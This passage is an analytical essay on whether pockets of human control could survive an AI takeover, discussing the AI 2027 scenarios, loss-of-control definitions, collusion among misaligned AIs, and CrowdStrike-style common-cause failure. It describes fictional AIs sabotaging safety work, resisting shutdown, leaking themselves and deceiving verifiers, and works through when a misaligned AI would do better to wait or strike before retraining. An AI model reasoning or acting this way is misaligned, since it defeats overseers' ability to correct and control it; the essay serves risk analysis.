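# Whether pockets of human-controlled territory could survive while AI takes over elsewhere

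## What it would mean for humans to keep control in some places

In the debate about risks from artificial intelligence, loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and humans have no clear way to regain control. Writers often treat humanity as a single party that either keeps control or loses it, although people live in about two hundred countries with separate armies, laws and power grids, and very different amounts of AI in daily use. These differences give rise to the hope that AI might end up running only some countries while humans go on governing others, and that people in the lost countries might move to the safe ones.

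Humans might lose control everywhere at once, because countries run the same software and buy the same chips, a copy of a program crosses a border in seconds, and whoever wins power in one place can turn to the next. Experts also disagree about whether control is at risk at all. According to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international panel of researchers, found opinion widely split, with some experts calling loss of control implausible and others finding it likely enough to matter. Whether people could keep power in some places is therefore a conditional question, which arises only if AI takes power elsewhere.

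### The basic terms

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that this could end in a struggle for power, because such a system may prefer a world in which it is fully in control. Human evaluators have so far spotted bad behaviour and penalised it, but that method fails once the misbehaviour is too subtle for people to notice or understand.

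An AI takeover happens when AI systems working against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power, either in one place or worldwide. Humans can also lose control without a takeover. For example, if an AI coding agent accidentally brought down a cloud service that half the world's companies depend on, many people would lose control of their affairs without any AI gaining control.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AIs that can copy themselves could become far more numerous than people and more powerful, and some writers have argued that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. If the AI itself held such a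 lead and used it fully, no country would stay under human government.

Many people doubt that any such lead is coming. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which AI never produces military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. The same school expects no AI catastrophe, so it offers little support to someone who expects a takeover and hopes to survive it in a safe place. That person has to believe that AI will be able to take over a country but unable or unwilling to take over all of them.

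A pocket, finally, is a territory or institution in which humans still make and enforce the important decisions while AI holds power outside it.

### Whether lost control can come back

Official definitions of loss of control disagree on whether the loss must be lasting, which matters a great deal for pockets of human control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be lasting. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

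Gruetzemacher bases a scheme on whether recovering control is costly or impossible. Where it is costly, governments need plans for responding; where it is impossible, all the useful work has to happen beforehand. If humans can win back lost ground, a pocket is a base for doing so and has to last only until they succeed. Otherwise, it must hold out indefinitely next to AI-controlled territory.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has made a careful attempt to sort out the definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate the disagreement with an AI coding tool that deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This counts as a loss of control under a literal reading of the European wording, but not under the 2025 report's wording, because people easily regained control.

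Stix and colleagues then went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions. Only 12 described their outcome concretely enough for anyone to put a price on it. They placed these 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. Economic damage stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

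score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 thus corresponds to $550 trillion. The graph suggested three degrees of loss:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. It lies below about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62, a line adapted from the threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
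- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The other four fall here.

A "bounded" loss is one whose total impact on society is limited. It could still touch every country on Earth before people contained it, whereas a pocket of human control would need the loss to stop at some border. Geography comes up only in a footnote, where an AI escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing and the damage is containable "or at least geographically constrained".

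Suppose AI took permanent control of Europe while humans went on governing Australia. Europeans could never regain control, so the loss would be too lasting to count as "bounded", but it would not have reached humanity as a whole, as "strict" requires. The scheme has no category for this case. Neither axis records where the loss happens, and because Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, a permanent but partial loss cannot score high on persistence and moderate on severity. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be a perfect measure.

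They do note that events in one nation or a handful can set off strict loss, which affects all nations. Gruetzemacher likewise notes that an incident may occur in a single state, while AI's entrenchment in the systems people depend on is worldwide. This counts against the hope that some territory could stay under human control, because a loss that begins in one place may well spread everywhere.

### Control by whom, and over what

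A different account, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), starts by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. The paper emphasizes what people can do for themselves rather than what they can make an AI do. For example, a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry.

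On this account, anyone in control needs four things. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening. They need "requisite variety", a cybernetics term for having enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances their surroundings produce. And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

Control is therefore always relative to who holds it and at what level. One group can keep it while another loses it, and losing it at a low level does not necessarily mean losing it higher up. One example is a delivery company that sets the routes while its drivers control the trucks.

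This leaves more room for human-controlled pockets than the Apollo scheme does, because it treats partial loss of control as ordinary. It also makes "humans control this territory" an incomplete claim. A town could run its own schools, police and courts but have no say over whether the AIs in control upstream dam the river. The people in charge might also be very few, since a territory ruled by a human dictator counts as human-controlled for the purposes of this report.

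Requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs a response to each disturbance it faces, makes control depend on a territory's neighbours as well. A government that chooses its goals freely and runs its affairs competently can still lose control if it cannot respond to everything that comes over the border. The capacity it needs depends on how strong the AI outside has become.

### Alive, tolerated or self-governing

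*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that catastrophes can destroy separately: biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and meaningful human agency, meaning people's practical ability to shape and revise the decisions that matter. People who talk about safe places often mean only that somebody survives, but keeping one of the three does not make up for permanently losing another.

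Survival is the easiest of the three to argue for. Human populations are scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would not kill everyone without some further mechanism. This is a fair argument that some people would survive somewhere, but it gives no reason to think they would control anything.

This report distinguishes three outcomes. In the first, humans are merely alive, either in hiding or under AI rule. In the second, they live on a reserve, which is land that an AI could take but chooses not to. They may manage their daily affairs there, but only as long as the AI leaves the land alone. In the third, they govern a pocket, and their safety depends at least partly on their own ability to keep AI power out.

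*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains an invented scenario that illustrates how people could survive an AI takeover for a time without governing themselves. Two AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) announce that they are the new government. More than a few percent but less than half of humanity accepts them. A world war follows between those who accept AI rule and those who reject it, and the side that accepts it wins with the AGI systems' help. The survivors lead pleasant, well-entertained lives, but they no longer have the power to investigate security questions. They therefore do not notice when the economy no longer depends on them, and the AGI systems then kill them.

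At the start of that story, the division is between large human populations, and by the end no humans are left anywhere. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is. But it gives a concrete reason to care about government as well as survival, because the comfortable survivors had given up the means of finding out that they were in danger.

Sienicki and Sienicki count humanity as disempowered when it permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation. A pocket of five million people could govern itself well for centuries without having such influence. Humanity would then count as disempowered, though the people in the pocket might reasonably feel that they were not.

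### Patchy in space, between institutions or in time

People who hope humans could keep control in some places usually imagine AI taking over some countries but not others. Control could also be divided between institutions in the same city, with AI running the banks and ports while human judges still decide cases and human officers still command the army. But human-run institutions would not give people somewhere to move to, as a human-run country might, and a court that depends on AI-run banks to pay its staff may not stay independent for long.

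Humans can also lose control unevenly over time. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expect the loss to emerge gradually rather than instantly, as AI models gain influence over social, economic and political decisions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists routes to takeover that range from one superintelligent system cooperating and then suddenly seizing power to gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step and they lose influence without any attack.

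A takeover that reaches some places later than others is easy to mistake for one that never reaches them. Halfway through a takeover that will eventually reach everywhere, a map would still show plenty of human territory. A country that falls ten years after its neighbours was not safe, although those ten years might be well worth having for a family deciding whether to move there.

### Five questions for any supposed safe place

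Whether a place could really be a pocket, and for how long, depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Is the AI already inside? A border is no help against software that people installed years ago. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has drawn its resilience from many peoples and institutions failing for unrelated reasons, and that this variety is shrinking: by late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market through which businesses connect their software to large language models. Sienicki and Sienicki add that protections which look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or sources of information. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If a pocket's power stations and ministries run on the model that has turned against people elsewhere, distance does not help.

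2. Can the AI outside attack it? Weapons are one route, and cyberattacks, engineered disease and persuasion are others. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs in order to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supply. Some of these on their own would be enough for it to survive locally or regionally. So an AI might hold one region and lack, for a time, the means to reach the rest. By the same reasoning, humans who had beaten it almost everywhere might still face a surviving foothold, a first place or set of resources that an AI holds securely against them.

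3. Can it supply itself? Food and fuel come first, then medicines, spare parts and computer chips. Even very large countries fall short on the last of these. India is trying to build AI under its own control, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) lists dependence on global semiconductor supply chains among its significant limitations. Shortages also spread, since electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics bring the food.

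4. Can it keep up as others grow? A pocket might be strong enough to deter an attack in its first year and hopelessly outmatched in its twentieth, if the economy and the arsenal outside grow much faster than its own. It could try to keep pace by using more AI itself, but then the first question comes back.

5. Can people get in? The hope was that people could move, which requires open borders, transport that still works, room for the newcomers and enough warning. A sudden takeover gives no warning. A slow one gives years of it and no obvious day on which to leave: Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say at what point control was lost. And a pocket that does open its doors has more people to feed, perhaps many times more than it had planned for.

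## The AI 2027 scenario, in which every country falls at once

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a fictional month-by-month account of how AI might escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 with two endings. In the "race" ending, which they based on what they found most plausible, no pocket of human control survives, because the AI does nothing openly hostile until it is already in charge almost everywhere.

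The dates in the scenario are not a current forecast. When it was published, 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's December update, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved part of the way back, bringing Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update shortened the forecasts slightly again and estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. These latest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Whether any place would stay safe depends more on how the takeover happens than on the year, and it could happen in much the same way in 2035.

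### From trusted adviser to worldwide attack

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government people votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

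Agent-4 stays in its data centre, keeps doing useful work, and uses its position to design a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is very good at office politics. Within a few months it is advising most senior officials in the US government, many of whom talk to it for hours a day, and by mid-2028 the public is using it too. AI 2027 says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 lobbied only as well as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because its advice is better than anyone else's and people who refuse it lose out to rivals who take it.

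The AIs then acquire an army with human consent. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about America. Both governments set up special economic zones in which AI plans everything and the usual rules do not apply. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, with somewhat different goals, and it alone understands what Agent-5 is doing. The two agree to support each other against the humans.

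In 2029, the misaligned American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal. Each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that is supposedly designed to help both countries flourish. International monitors watch the replacement, but Consensus-1 actually serves the misaligned AIs that designed it, and no rival AI remains.

Consensus-1 still waits while more zones open around the world. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled them, along with large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to build on land where people live, expands around them for about three months, and then kills almost everyone in one coordinated attack. Drones hunt down the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

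In the scenario, people lose control about two and a half years before they die. "AI 2027" gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. Afterwards poverty ends, cures arrive for most diseases, and presidents and managers keep giving orders that no longer matter. A family looking for a safe country in 2029 would have seen little reason to leave its own.

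Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. He was much more confident that by the end of 2027 in the story, humans had no way to recover their position.

### Why it does not start with one country

Consensus-1 is inside the governments, armies and factories of the two strongest countries before it does anything hostile, so it doesn't need to seize one region first and spread from there. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in their notes to the scenario, put about 70% of the world's AI computing power in the United States, and the story gives China about 12%. That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else, so no third country could build an AI to match the one the two powers share.

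AI 2027 gives much less detail on how the other 190-odd countries fall. European leaders, India, Israel and Russia demand a pause in October 2027, and the rest of the world watches the arms build-up in horror. Then, in late 2029, every government accepts robot zones because early investors in them have become trillionaires. For anyone who hopes for a pocket, this is the least well supported part of the scenario, since real governments often turn down profitable things out of fear, pride or religion. A government that refused would at least keep Consensus-1 out of its own ministries, but there would still be robot factories across the border.

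A revolt in one region would also warn everyone else. In late 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, and they still have nuclear weapons and greater physical strength. If it took one country then, the others would be alarmed and still able to fight. Lifland similarly argues that the more widely an escaped AI copies itself, the more likely it is that somebody notices and that people rally against it. In the story, one leaked memo about Agent-4 sets off demands for a pause, but no pause follows. The strength of this argument therefore depends on how much more people would do about an open revolt than about a memo.

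Even if the warned countries could not counterattack at once, they might build a competing AI. This is a strong reason to include every advanced country in the takeover, since any that survived would have chips, engineers and a strong motive to build one quickly. Lifland argues that an escaped AI would command few chips and would soon fall behind the AIs still improving inside the big companies, and an AI holding a single region might well do the same. This danger never arises in the race ending. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, Kokotajlo pictures the leading AIs and their companies buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028. After the treaty, the infrastructure running Consensus-1 would also have to search for hidden data centres.

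By comparison, the AI loses very little by waiting. If it wants the resources of space, it loses only a tiny fraction of them by starting a few years later. The delay also gives it time to build a robot economy that can keep its power stations and chip factories running without human workers.

Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact length of the wait. He also conceded that it might be slightly odd for the AI to be certain that humans will not take back control, yet not quite certain that it could manage without them.

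### When waiting pays and when it does not

The choice between acting now and acting later comes down to a short calculation. Suppose an AI that attacks now has a 0.3 chance of taking over the world, and that after some years of entrenching itself it would have a 0.9 chance. (These figures are purely illustrative.) While it waits, its developers may shut it down, retrain it or replace it with a model that has different goals, or a rival AI may overtake it. Call the risk of any of these r. Then:

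chance of success by waiting = (1 − r) × 0.9

If r is 0.4, waiting gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than 0.3, so the AI should wait. If r is 0.8, waiting gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it should act early. The two options are equal when r is two thirds. An AI with these odds should therefore wait even if it thinks it is somewhat more likely than not to be replaced.

This assumes that anything short of the whole world is worthless to the AI, which may not be true. Suppose there is a further 0.3 chance that an early attack fails to take the world but leaves the AI holding one country, which it values half as much as the whole world. Acting early is then worth 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, and the break-even risk falls from two thirds to one half. If the AI values a country at only a hundredth of the world, these figures hardly change. A partial takeover is therefore more likely to come from an AI with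 modest goals than from one that wants the whole world.

Agent-4's patience makes sense on these terms. OpenBrain is going to replace it with Agent-5, but Agent-4 is designing Agent-5, so it loses almost nothing by being replaced. Many real systems might be in a weaker position. Kokotajlo and Lifland give several reasons why a misaligned AI might try to escape early. It might find it hard to pass its goals on to a successor. Getting caught might do it little harm, if a company in a hurry applies only hasty fixes to the copies it still holds. And escaped copies could act quickly without waiting for human approval. Lifland thinks the case for escape is strongest for an AI that cannot shape its successor and believes it is "kind of screwed either way".

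AIs that expect to be replaced are therefore the most likely to make early, partial takeover attempts. As overseers get better at catching and retiring misaligned models, such models have more reason to act before they are ready. Better oversight is probably still worth this risk, because on the figures above an early attempt fails to take over the world seven times in ten, and a failed attempt would alert everyone to the danger.

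### An AI that could not wait

In the gentler "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides to shut Agent-4 down and Agent-4 doesn't resist, which Kokotajlo has since called a flaw. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, Agent-4 fights back, and two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely than the single clear leader in *AI 2027*, so the newer scenario may be more realistic on that point.

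Veld's Agent-4 expects to be detected, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with China's leading AI. When the US government orders its shutdown, it leaks itself onto the open internet and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that America switched it off for refusing to serve American dominance. The US government threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4, and sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power for states that let American inspectors into their large data centres.

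America's closest allies and some other countries take the offer. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse it and begin running Agent-4 on minor tasks. As tension rises, many of them let it aim their drones and missiles.

Here, misaligned AI gains a foothold in some countries but not others. The governments that chose to let Agent-4 in had heard the warning about it but feared the United States more, so a public alarm may divide countries as easily as it unites them. The stand-off is brief. By December the misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, but they cannot wait for better odds, because the Americans have far more chips and their AI, Elara-3, would soon be too far ahead to catch.

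The two AIs try to provoke a world war. Iran's drones hit a data centre, but the Americans limit their retaliation, and the two AIs settle for a deal. They get three quarters of the universe beyond Earth, while Elara-3 and its human allies get the remaining quarter and Earth itself. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would much prefer a near-certain three quarters to a one-in-ten chance of everything.

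Humans survive and end up in control of Earth, under a world government led by the United States, because Elara-3 is on their side and is strong enough that its opponents would probably lose an all-out war. Without Elara-3, it is hard to see what the countries that turned Agent-4 down could have bargained with. Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

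### Whether misaligned AIs would stick together

In the original story, no leading AI is on the human side, and the fall of every country depends on the American and Chinese systems joining forces. If they had fought, people might have played one against the other. In the LessWrong thread, Lukas Finnveden argued that the merger is the natural outcome, because if all the superintelligences are misaligned, they would probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

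Scott Alexander, who later rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more readable, described a similar worry on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after talking to Kokotajlo. Perhaps three to ten companies will be able to train the largest models. If all copies of one company's model share the same values, they may act as a single bloc, and the blocs could make treaties with each other as countries do. Humans would bargain at a disadvantage because they have billions of competing agendas.

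Another commenter, GideonF, doubted that the AIs would keep cooperating. If three of them plan to split the future equally, each expects a third. One of them might do better by offering to help humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80%. If the three-way plot is sure to succeed, switching sides gives the defector a larger expected share whenever its chance of winning and then receiving its 80% is above about 42%, because 0.42 × 0.8 is roughly a third. If the plot might fail, the required chance is lower.

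The researcher Tom Davidson added reasons to think that AIs could find humans attractive partners. A single AI defector could inform on all the others. Humans can make offers openly and back them with courts and contracts that they already have reasons to honour, whereas AIs plotting a coup are breaking the law and lying, which makes their promises to one another less credible. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other once they have overthrown the old rules. Humans might not need to offer much either, if the AI can get most of what it wants from a modest amount of resources.

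Thane Ruthenis replied that no such deal would be real, because ordinary humans could not verify or enforce a superintelligence's promise. The AI would help people for as long as it needed their help, then betray them. People might ask it for tools to check its good faith, but it could design those tools to exploit flaws in their checking software or their reasoning.

This argument seems right about an AI that is far cleverer than people and no longer needs them. It is weaker earlier on, while people still control the electricity and the chips, and it barely applies to bargains that require little of the AI after the agreement is made. Alexander describes one such bargain, an amnesty under which an AI that admits to being misaligned gets something it wants, such as its own data centre with free power. Kokotajlo's main worry about the amnesty was that humans, rather than the AI, might break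 the bargain, since AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might not tolerate a confessed misaligned AI running in a data centre. An AI that expected this would not admit to being misaligned.

Finnveden favours trying to make such deals, but he put the chance that humans would offer a large share of future resources below 50%, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also doubted that people could tell which AI to trust. In Veld's scenario, for example, Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly reports that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 obscures the evidence so well that the human scientists cannot be sure.

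So a defector is a real possibility, and one early defector might be enough to expose a plot before every country fell. But it could not easily put humans back in charge. If people beat two superintelligences with the help of a third, they would still have to live alongside the third. Unless they had gained some hold over it, they would be on a reserve, safe for as long as it chose to keep its word.

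### A messier version

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, thinks that well-prepared regions could defend themselves. Kokotajlo conceded in reply that whatever really happens will probably be "a lot less... clean" than the story, and that he could imagine something closer to a messy war than to a single decisive strike. AI 2027 was written under pressure to keep it simple and short.

A messy war would presumably leave humans holding some territory after the first attack, whereas in *AI 2027* the attack leaves them with none. Kokotajlo doubts that they could keep this territory. He argues that even if France's power stations and networks withstood superhuman hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies, both in the middle of an industrial explosion. In his view, the AI would by then be both more capable and in a stronger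 position.

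## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the sharing of AI models across borders

In *AI 2027*, countries lose control together because the AIs wait until they can strike everywhere at once. This could also happen without anyone planning it, if countries depend on the same software and it has a fault. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed millions of computers around the world. Although unrelated to AI takeover, the outage shows that a shared fault can cross almost every border within 78 minutes and still miss some places.

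### A faulty update on 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors large organisations' computers for cyberattacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early as the computer starts up so it can catch malicious programs that start later. But an error in that part can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new methods of attack. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch dating from February of that year. One type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information about what the computer was doing, but the code on the computer supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the early files accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so Falcon never had to read it. The company's tests missed the mismatch for the same reason. On 19 July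 a new file required a specific value in that position. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first item, past the end of its list in memory, and Windows crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It did not try the file on a few customers before sending it to the rest. New versions of the Falcon program did go out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution covered small files like this one. A customer running an older version of Falcon could still receive the bad file.

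Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionately large because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list, and cost the Fortune 500 $5.4 billion (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). On the damage scale that Stix and colleagues use for AI incidents, that loss scores about 66, slightly above the line between a "deviation" and a "bounded" loss of control.

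A group at the University of California, San Diego was already scanning hospital networks from outside when the outage began, as part of a project to detect ransomware attacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which the group had data, or 34%. The services that failed included systems for viewing patients' records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. Of the outages the group timed by scanning network addresses, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

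Recovery was slow because a computer that keeps crashing cannot download its own repair, so someone had to go to each machine. CrowdStrike estimated that about 99% of the Windows computers running its software were online by 29 July. The fault took 78 minutes to spread and ten days to clear up, even though nothing was actively resisting the repair and over 99% of the world's Windows computers had never crashed. People trying to remove a misaligned AI from ministries and power stations might have neither advantage.

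### Who escaped

The bad file did not affect Macs or Linux computers. It also missed Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes, so the time of day probably mattered. The file went out just after midnight in New York, when many office computers are off, and in the early afternoon in Sydney.

China was the largest area that the outage mostly missed. The BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that hardly anyone there uses CrowdStrike, since few Chinese organisations will buy from an American firm that has spoken out about cyber threats from Beijing. China also relies less on Microsoft than most countries do. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei dominate its cloud computing market, and a local partner, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's Chinese services separately from the rest of Microsoft's network. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft outage leaves China largely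 untouched as tech self-sufficiency campaign pays off* also reports that Chinese airlines and banks were largely unaffected.

But the failure did affect some organisations in China. Guests complained that they could not check into Sheraton, Marriott and Hyatt hotels in Chinese cities, and Hong Kong's airport lost some services. The hotels relied on the same systems as hotels abroad. Whether an organisation crashed depended on the software it had bought, and China largely escaped because most of its organisations had bought something else.

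The Chinese government had spent years replacing foreign technology for reasons of national security, and this happened to protect the country from a fault that no one knew about, the missing twenty-first item. The policy did not make Chinese software more reliable. A similar mistake by a Chinese security company might have grounded flights in Shanghai but not in New York.

### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

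*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that engineers divide a common-cause failure into two parts. The root cause is the basic defect, here the mismatch between the 21 inputs expected and the 20 supplied. The coupling factor is what exposes many machines to that defect, such as a shared design, software, maintenance staff or location. Here it was the Falcon software and a system that sent everyone the same file at once. CrowdStrike could have prevented the worldwide outage by addressing either part. A better test would have caught the mismatch, and a staged release would have confined the crashes to a few customers.

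A shared cause greatly raises the odds that every region fails. Suppose the world consists of ten regions, each with a 10% chance of losing control to AI over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, so humans would almost certainly keep control somewhere.

Now suppose that half of each region's risk comes from a single cause that would strike all of them, such as a flaw in a model that they all use. The chance that all ten fail is then approximately:

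P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

- P is the chance that every region loses control.
- p is the chance that any given region loses control, here 0.1.
- β (beta) is the share of that risk that comes from the common cause, here 0.5.
- n is the number of regions, here 10.

The first term is the chance that the common cause strikes, and the second is the chance that all the regions fail separately. With these numbers the first term is 0.05 and the second is about one in ten trillion, so the total is about 5%. That is 500 million times what it would be if the regions failed independently. Splitting the world into a hundred regions instead of ten would not help, because the first term does not depend on n. Even if the common cause accounted for only 1% of each region's risk, the chance of losing every region would be one in a thousand.

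The engineer K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975, and reliability engineers still use it widely. A standard checklist for industrial safety equipment gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and an older checklist allows up to 30% for the worst designs. Nobody has measured the value for countries and AI, so the 50% here is an illustration.

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the model assumes a common cause takes down everything. That did not happen in 2024. Suppose that one of the ten regions, such as China, does not share the common cause but has its own 10% risk. For all ten to fail, the common cause must strike the other nine and the tenth must fail by itself. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. A second separate region would bring this down to 0.05%. Each separate region therefore makes total loss ten times less likely, while adding regions that share the flaw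 makes almost no difference.

This arithmetic covers only the first failure. It leaves out anything that the nine lost regions might then do to the tenth.

### What AI systems have in common

AI has many coupling factors, which are shared features that can make separate systems fail together. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and every copy of the model has the same weights. If fifty governments use a model with a hidden flaw, all fifty are exposed to it. Chin and colleagues note that three companies supply most of the business market for access to such models.

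If a country uses an AI model over the internet, the developer can change the model for every customer at once, much as CrowdStrike could with its software. If the country downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, a later bad update can't reach it, but it still gets any flaw already in the weights.

A country may not avoid the problem by choosing a different developer from its neighbours, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random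 guessing.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and architectures. One of Google's models and one sold by another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing and had no easy way of knowing it.

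Kim and colleagues also simulated how such agreement would affect a job market. Each employer ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, because the models tended to reject the same people. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any recruiter would have turned down, so not all of this is shared error.

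*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares AI models with human forecasters, which is more useful than comparing them with random guessing because some wrong answers tempt people too. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival American companies, had correlations of between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The errors of people in a crowd usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging equally reliable forecasters, three models with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

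*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, in some cases because the test itself was faulty. Bad answer keys could hardly explain the forecasting results, though, because actual events determine the correct answers to those questions.

These studies measure wrong answers to exam questions and wrong forecasts, which are very different from seeking power. But they suggest that companies working separately with similar data and methods end up with similar models. If every developer rewards behaviour that human evaluators like, and a model can win approval by hiding its faults, then several developers might produce models that hide their faults, even if they share no code. The training method would then be the coupling factor, and changing supplier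 would not remove it.

### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

A fault can also spread from one AI to the next, because AI agents increasingly read and build on each other's work. Rausand and Lundteigen call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from common-cause failure. In the outage of 19 July 2024, each crashed computer had received the bad file directly, not from another crashed computer.

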